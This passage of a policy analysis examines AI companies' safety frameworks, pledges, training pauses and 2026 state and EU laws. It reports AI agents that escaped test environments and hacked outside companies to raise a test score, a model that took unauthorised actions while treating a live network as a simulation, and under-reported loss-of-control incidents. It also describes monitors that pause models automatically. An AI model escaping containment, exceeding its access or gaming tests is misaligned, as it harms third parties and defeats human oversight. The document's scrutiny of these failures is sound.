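Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause and to OpenAI's decision to make previously mandatory testing for political disinformation voluntary. Another critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the whole document "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at its highest threshold, Critical.

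That gap became important in 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, although its September announcement still pointed readers to the April 2025 version. Like Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI was revising its rules just when it had a model that triggered them. Such a revision can tighten the rules as well as loosen them, and OpenAI had said it was strengthening its safeguards.

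OpenAI's other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, appears stricter. Written to satisfy Californian and European rules, it commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless OpenAI adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. That commitment makes no allowance for what competitors do. However, OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable, and OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. If a rival cut corners on safety, the two documents would give different guidance.

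Google DeepMind moved from a pledge to a recommendation. In its first framework, from May 2024, it committed to pause development or deployment, or to adopt tighter procedures, if a model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and made its own adoption of them depend partly on whether other developers did the same. The 2026 version still pairs its thresholds with recommended security levels from RAND's five-level scale. Google recommends the third level for a model that greatly accelerates AI research and the fourth for one that automates it.

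Meta classes a model as Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot reduce that risk. Taken literally, the second test depends on what else is available. If a rival released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable a catastrophe, and could drop to the class below even if its capabilities had not changed. Meta may not intend to read the test that way, and the first test would still apply.

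The reviewers found that xAI had numerical thresholds but no procedure connecting them to release decisions, so it would not need an escape clause to release a model that crossed one.

One reviewer concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta share a principle that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The Carnegie Endowment's argument for escape clauses partly supports that principle, but none of these developers has agreed to let anyone else decide whether a rival's conduct justifies applying its commitments less strictly.

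### Three promises that came due

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research into controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It created a team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

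OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do. Neither statement explains what happened to the promised computing power. OpenAI had not specified how it would count the 20% or when in the four years it would provide the computing power, so in theory it could still claim to be on schedule until July 2027.

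This promise should have become easier to keep over time. Suppose a company can use 100 units of computing power a year when it promises 20, and its supply then triples every year. After three years it has 2,700 units, and the promised 20 are less than 1% of them. The promise was hard to keep only at the start, when chips were scarce and every team wanted them, and that is when the team that had been promised the computing power reportedly didn't get it. By the definitions used for Larch, OpenAI withdrew this promise in practice without saying so. The promise resembles the corporate climate targets that Lu and colleagues found had disappeared from company reports.

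Under the White House commitments, companies were to publish safety evaluations with every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and made it free to the public within days. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google considered this an experimental release to gather feedback before the full launch, and that it had already tested the model for safety. Google published a six-page summary about three weeks later and a fuller version at the end of April.

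This was the worse kind of postponement, because the public could use the model during the wait. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the delay, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Its explanation is partly reasonable, because companies do run limited trials before a launch. But a model that anyone can use for free is not a limited trial, and a company that may call any release experimental can delay its reports indefinitely. Wang and colleagues had given Google the point for publishing safety evaluations, based on its record up to December 2024. Three months later, with a competitive model ready, Google released it before publishing the safety report. Such scores reflect what a company did under the conditions of the time, which can change quickly.

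xAI's promise was the easiest of the three to keep. In February 2025, during the Paris summit that the Seoul signatories had accepted as their deadline, xAI published a draft framework. The draft covered only future models not yet in development, and the company said it would release an updated version within three months. xAI did not comment when that date, 10 May, passed. It released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July and the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late.

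xAI gave no explanation when the deadline passed, so the reason is a matter of guesswork. The expense of writing a few pages can hardly have been an obstacle. A shortage of people to write them is more plausible, as the Future of Life Institute found no evidence in 2026 that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The document did eventually arrive, but it was thin. For chemical and biological weapons, xAI set a numerical limit using its own set of test questions, and it listed filters and safety training in general terms without specifying which measures would follow if a model exceeded the limit. So the schedule slipped, and the standard at the end of it was too vague for anyone to say whether xAI had met it.

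### What outside ratings can show

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven AI researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies from A to F, based on evidence it supplied. These are the grades for the part on safety frameworks, beside those from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
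| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F |

Anthropic's grade rose between the two editions, even though the company dropped its general pledge to pause in the same period. The reviewers disliked the change. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended reversing it. The grade could still rise because the panel assessed how well a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the process, and Anthropic had added detailed threat models, regular risk reports and outside review. The criteria don't include whether a company has kept its earlier promises, so the higher grade doesn't show that Anthropic's promises became more reliable in 2026.

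Small movements in the grades may mean little. The institute averages letter grades from several reviewers, who choose their own weights for each question, and the panel had a new member in 2026. The institute also campaigns as well as rating companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the latest results by saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", as quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential but publishes the evidence it gave them, so readers can check the facts behind the grades.

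The facts are often more useful than the grades. Outsiders can learn from published documents that OpenAI's leaders may override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that Google has not made clear who could halt a release against its executives' wishes. They can just as easily find out which companies never produced a framework. Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, both promised at Seoul to publish one by February 2025, which required no filters, guards or delay to any model. Neither had done so by June 2026, when the institute finished collecting evidence.

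Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside a company. The institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their weights, has to assume that their official reports are truthful, and often cannot tell a secretive company from a negligent one. It sent all nine companies a questionnaire to fill some of these gaps, and five replied. Both Wang's study and the index therefore provide the weakest evidence on security, probably the most expensive promise to keep.

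In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied the report and said the team remained. The text of OpenAI's published framework would be the same whether or not the team had been disbanded.

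## Costly steps AI developers took in 2026, promised or not

AI developers took some of their most expensive precautions of 2026 without having promised to, or after withdrawing a promise. These steps are easier to judge if we distinguish restraint, which is a costly act of caution, from commitment, which is an act that a company has bound itself to beforehand.

Suppose that Larch, the developer in the earlier examples, stops training for six weeks after an alarming incident in testing. Larch has kept a commitment if its framework requires the halt, and has otherwise shown restraint. The public is equally safe during those six weeks whether or not Larch had promised to stop, but only the commitment gives rivals and regulators a reason to expect Larch to stop again after the next incident.

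### Anthropic's limits on military use

In February 2026, around the time it withdrew its general pledge to pause, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow two uses. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* lists them as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The blog Controlplane Labs describes narrower limits, on autonomous weapons without human oversight and on mass domestic surveillance.

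Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to give way. Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract and could have been blacklisted by the government, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic did not drop its limits, and the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, on terms that Atlas Daily says left broad room for military use. These accounts date from around the time of the dispute, so they do not show how much business Anthropic eventually lost or whether the label still applied in December.

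Anthropic therefore kept one promise under heavy pressure around the time it dropped another, though a source told reporters that the timing was a coincidence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the end of the pause pledge by saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were racing ahead, according to Futurism. By the same reasoning, refusing the Pentagon would not help anyone if OpenAI was ready to step in, but Anthropic still refused.

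The two promises differed in how much Anthropic could lose by keeping them. Losing a contract is a limited loss, though the blacklisting could have cost more by driving away other customers who work with the Pentagon. The loss from a pause has no obvious limit, because the pause lasts until someone works out how to make the model safe. The military limits also left Anthropic free to keep building better models. Nobody needed a difficult test to tell whether the limits applied, whereas Anthropic had struggled to say whether its models had crossed a capability threshold.

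### Training halts after the summer's break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Fortune's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some of the training.

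Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model initially treated its environment as a simulation, and continued to do so after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. If the pause had already lasted that long by the start of September, it probably began before Anthropic's earlier statement. A company that has not promised to pause need not tell anyone when it does, so outsiders may learn about a pause late or never.

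The incidents also prompted *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down, and its premise was that no company could realistically do so alone. Yet within about six weeks, both companies had announced pauses.

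Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the letter, and hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of a model. The letter may well have made pausing easier to defend. But the pauses were short, partial and close together, so neither company lost much ground to the other. In the engine maker example, Alder suffered most when it met the standard alone. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about what a company would do if it had to stop for months while its rivals continued.

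Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This is a better design than a fixed return date because a team that falls behind has to stay longer. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test.

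OpenAI adopted a rule that resembles an if-then commitment. New monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and the activity pauses automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Staff therefore don't have to decide during an expensive run whether the problem is bad enough to justify stopping. OpenAI can presumably still change the rule or switch the tools off, but it would have to do so deliberately.

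In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It was the company's second slowdown in about two months, and both followed safety failures. After the summer's pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

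On 12 June 2026 the White House forced a costly halt by barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, and the company had to disable both models for all customers worldwide, The Next Web reported. The government was worried about a jailbreak, which Anthropic said had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. After that, a developer considering a voluntary pause had to take into account that the government might impose a worse one.

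### What Anthropic announced in November

In September Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that safety work needed time to catch up with what the models could do. On 30 November he described what Anthropic was doing about it:

- Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model, called pretraining, from November until at least January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values.
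- It held back general releases of new frontier models until it had improved its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of model development.
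- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Unlike the summer pauses, the training delay did not follow an incident. Amodei says Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

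Some coverage makes the steps sound more temporary than Amodei does. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, writes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a passage in which Amodei calls only the 14-day wait "an experiment", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. Amodei describes the actions as a whole as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". That is an intention to commit later, so Parekh is right that Anthropic has not yet bound itself.

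The one thing Anthropic bound itself to that autumn was giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company, Nolan reported in September (*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Amodei says Anthropic "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to this. The evaluators include METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and they have access to models much as employees do, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

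### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so a training run that starts in January can use what its researchers have discovered since November.

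The 14-day wait should do more if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about four months.

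The wait has a modest effect because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose Larch's old model lets its researchers work 2.5 times as fast as they could without AI, and its new one 3 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, Larch does 35 days' worth of unaided research instead of 42. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the difference in just over two days. If the old model had sped up research only 1.5 times, making up the difference would have taken 7 days. A waiting period therefore slows a company most when each model is much better than the last, which is also when an untested new model is most worrying.

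Häggström thinks the step is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits, which gives a total delay of 84 days. By Gould and Bostock's figures, the delay would be even shorter. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which is a conditional promise of sorts but sets no threshold that anyone else could check.

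The November steps may matter more for safety than the estimates suggest. Anthropic said it was delaying its next model to improve security and alignment, and six weeks' work on protecting the weights is useful even if the model is nearly as capable as it would have been without the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The waiting period also gives the company practice. Lifland wanted a longer one but still counts this as a benefit, since a company that has worked out how to keep a new model away from its researchers for 14 days could do it for 90 if a law required it.

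Amodei also hopes to influence competitors. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. There were few signs of a wider slowdown in November. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But a day earlier, Constantin notes, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

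### Did the delay really cost Anthropic much?

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, while the AI Futures Project expects it to make almost no difference to when dangerous models arrive. Both could be right, because customers may get the next model weeks late, which costs Anthropic revenue, while its research slows only slightly. In that case, the delay would be expensive for the company but give the public little extra time before dangerous models arrive.

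Outsiders cannot easily check even the commercial cost. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be using the pause for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly. The embedded evaluators could help settle such questions if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

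Investors did not treat the delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, only eleven days after the company listed on the stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). BP's shareholders, by contrast, had pressed the company to give up its climate pledge. The rise may have had other causes, since Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Carrying on at full speed can also harm a company whose reputation rests on caution, and Anthropic was already under pressure on safety. Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

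### Which steps did an earlier promise require?

The table compares the year's main voluntary steps with what each company had already promised.

| When | Step | Did an earlier promise require it? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic refuses two military uses | Yes, its own stated limits |
| Summer | OpenAI halts some training for two weeks | Apparently not; it acted because of the break-in |
| Summer | Anthropic halts training of unreleased models for several weeks | Apparently not; it had withdrawn its general pledge in February |
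| September | OpenAI delays its most powerful models | Unclear; it gave an incident as the reason |
| September | Anthropic gives evaluators permanent access | No, but this became a new commitment |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining | No, unless one of its two conditional promises applied |
| November | Anthropic holds back general releases | Possibly, in part |
| November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | No |

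On 1 September, OpenAI had classed its model Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, so its framework may have contributed to that month's delay. Anthropic's hold on releases is also hard to classify. Anthropic had to hold the models back if the classifiers fell short of the ASL-3 standard it still promises against weapons misuse, but the hold was voluntary if they were inadequate only against other misuse, such as hacking. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi had written that the new policy contained "no commitments, only statements of intent". That goes too far, because Anthropic still promises the weapons safeguards, but it describes the training delay well.

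Cost does not always stop a developer from pausing, since Anthropic twice halted or delayed training within months of withdrawing its promise to do so. These pauses don't show that the promise was unnecessary, because Anthropic chose how long they lasted and what they covered. Its 2025 policy might have required a pause of years at a threshold like the one it met in November. Instead, it delayed one training run by at least six weeks, a delay it had decided it could bear.

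A company can also end a pause chosen this way when it becomes too expensive, without breaking its word. If Anthropic starts training in January with its security work unfinished, it will have missed only its own standard for when that work is good enough. Ending the evaluators' access quietly would be much harder, because METR, SecureBio and Accenture would know at once.

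## What the law adds to a company's own safety framework

AI developers decided for themselves how long the pauses of 2026 would last, but they have slightly less freedom with the promises in their safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted related rules. Under most of these laws, however, a developer that finds a promise too expensive may lower the standard without anyone else's agreement.

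### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators turned away from liability and towards transparency partly because of the controversy over that bill.

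The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the protection of unreleased weights. But the law sets no capability threshold and no minimum strength for any safeguard.

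A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. It does not need permission, and the law does not limit the reasons it may give. For example, it could say that its filters cost too much and that its rivals have released similar models, as long as this is true.

Suppose Larch, the developer in the earlier examples, cuts its filter test from 100 hours to 20 on 1 June and releases its model the next day. It has until 1 July to publish the new framework. When it releases the model, Larch must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and what it did to fulfil the framework, so a careful reader might notice the change sooner. The law does not make clear which version of the framework Larch must follow in June. The Attorney General could argue that the published version applies.

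If Larch instead left the 100-hour test on its website but released the model with 20-hour filters, it would break the law. SB 53 therefore bans companies from ignoring a promise but lets them publicly weaken one. Larch could also delete any single promise, but not the whole framework, because the law still requires a framework that covers the ten subjects.

The law also leaves escape clauses in place. A company has to comply with its framework as written, so if the framework lets it relax a safeguard when a rival does, using that clause complies with the law. The law is stricter in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that people could get in similar form elsewhere only if the other source is not an AI model. Larch could discount weapons advice that is already in a library book, but not advice that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot.

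### Fines, tips and a hack that did not count

A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company with these duties. Unlike the EPA's diesel penalties, the fine does not rise with the cost of complying. If a safeguard would cost Larch $50 million and a court counted one violation, Larch would save $49 million by breaking the framework even if it paid the maximum fine, leaving aside legal fees and bad publicity.

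The ban on misleading statements may matter more than the fine. The law bars a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance or how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects safety staff who report violations, and it requires large developers to run an internal channel where those staff can report anonymously.

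Tips are important because the state has no routine way of checking. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favorable. It argues that companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and has the state verify what they claim. Legislators can later use the evidence to write better rules. This makes sense if the state does verify the claims, and the paper argues that California still has to strengthen its means of doing so.

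The summer's hacks showed that the state might not hear about many incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. It covers loss of control or theft of model weights that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the first one.

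### New York, Illinois and the threat of a federal override

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. The law closely follows California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences minor but meaningful and think the convergence matters more. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states leave it to companies to write their own frameworks, so a company could later lower any standard it sets.

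Federal law could displace these state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state regulation of frontier AI. Although the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, President Trump ordered the Justice Department that December to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and in November 2026 Ziosi and her co-authors were still advising California on how to implement SB 53.

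### The European Union's Code of Practice

European rules give an outside regulator somewhat more influence. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. That duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission start fining companies a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

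The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the EU AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and follow it. The company can revise the framework without approval from the Commission's AI Office, but it must record what it changed and why, and send the office the new version within five business days.

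The main difference from California is that the company has a legal duty to reduce the risk whatever its framework contains. If Larch cut its test to 20 hours, the Commission could decide that 20 hours was not enough. California could object only if Larch had failed to publish the change, misled people about it or broken its own rules.

The Code also makes it harder for a company to justify its own risks by pointing to a riskier rival. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks from that model to be acceptable. Since the company proposes the criteria, it might argue that a rival has already created the danger, but the AI Office would not have to agree. OpenAI took the stricter reading and included no exception for rivals in the document it wrote for these rules. A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it must then show its compliance with the Act in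 another way.

### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic has described the framework as its response to SB 53 and similar rules, and its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go further.

Keeping voluntary promises separate from the framework published under SB 53 does little for a company that wants to change a promise openly, since the law would allow that anyway. When Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026, it published its reasons, which is roughly what the law requires. The separation helps when a company falls short of a promise, because small lapses like the four Anthropic admitted in 2024 could each cost it up to $1 million if they broke the SB 53 framework. A company facing such penalties has good reason to include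 in that framework only what it is sure of achieving.

Several of Anthropic's most interesting promises are therefore outside the legal duty to comply, unless the compliance framework repeats them. They include the two conditional promises to delay development, the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request outside reviews. The same is true of the steps Amodei announced in November, such as the 14-day wait.

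Anthropic's voluntary policy may be less separate from its legal framework than it looks. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policy fits that description quite well. The Attorney General could argue that Anthropic has to comply with both documents. Anthropic could reply that it has clearly labelled one of them as its framework under the law, and no court has considered the question. The law's ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid because it covers anything a developer tells people about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary Risk Report.

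### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's first big case over the summer's hacks relies on much older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

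The first claim depends partly on OpenAI's own promises. Bonta alleges that the company told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it removed safeguards from them during testing, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and did not follow its internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

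None of this has been proved. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena in September while monitoring the rest of the industry (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He complained that OpenAI had sent little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

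The state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations, and make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but the total could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer separately.

This route punishes a company for misleading people, and openly lowering a standard misleads nobody. It therefore fits OpenAI's promise of computing power, which the company reportedly dropped without saying so, better than it fits Anthropic's rewrite. It may also lead developers to make fewer and vaguer assurances, since prosecutors can quote the definite ones. The nuisance claim avoids that drawback because it concerns the danger itself, so Bonta could bring it against a company that had never promised anything.

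If the state wins, a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, and OpenAI would have to return to court to loosen them. A court-approved settlement could do the same.

California attorney general Rob Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. Unlike the Seoul commitments, this agreement was made with a named official, but he still has to enforce it. The campaign group Economic Security Project has called on him to review whether OpenAI's adherence to it provides enough independent oversight.

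Other states have used consumer-protection law, mostly over harm to people who talk to ChatGPT. Florida's suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

### What Anthropic owes its investors

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it can also be liable for misleading its investors. If it told them that a model was below a threshold when it knew otherwise, or that a safeguard was in place when it was not, shareholders who lost money could sue. This probably gives Anthropic a stronger reason to be accurate than a $1 million fine does.

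Securities law protects people who buy shares, and they may not object to a weaker safeguard. BP's most influential shareholders, for example, wanted it to drop its climate pledge. A listed company can lower a safety standard and still comply with securities law if it tells its investors.

### The Paris Call and Amodei's proposed law

Governments were still seeking voluntary commitments in late 2026. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company could hardly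 break the testing promise, because it can always decide that a test was not appropriate. The Paris Call is weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, whose signatories at least agreed to set thresholds.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency laws had been right while the risks were unclear but were no longer enough. He compared advanced models to aircraft, which cannot fly until a regulator has certified them. He proposed that qualified third parties test each large model for its risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

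In November Amodei asked Congress for a law based on five principles. Constantin reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Amodei also wants a legal speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, with a waiting period of at least 60 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted.

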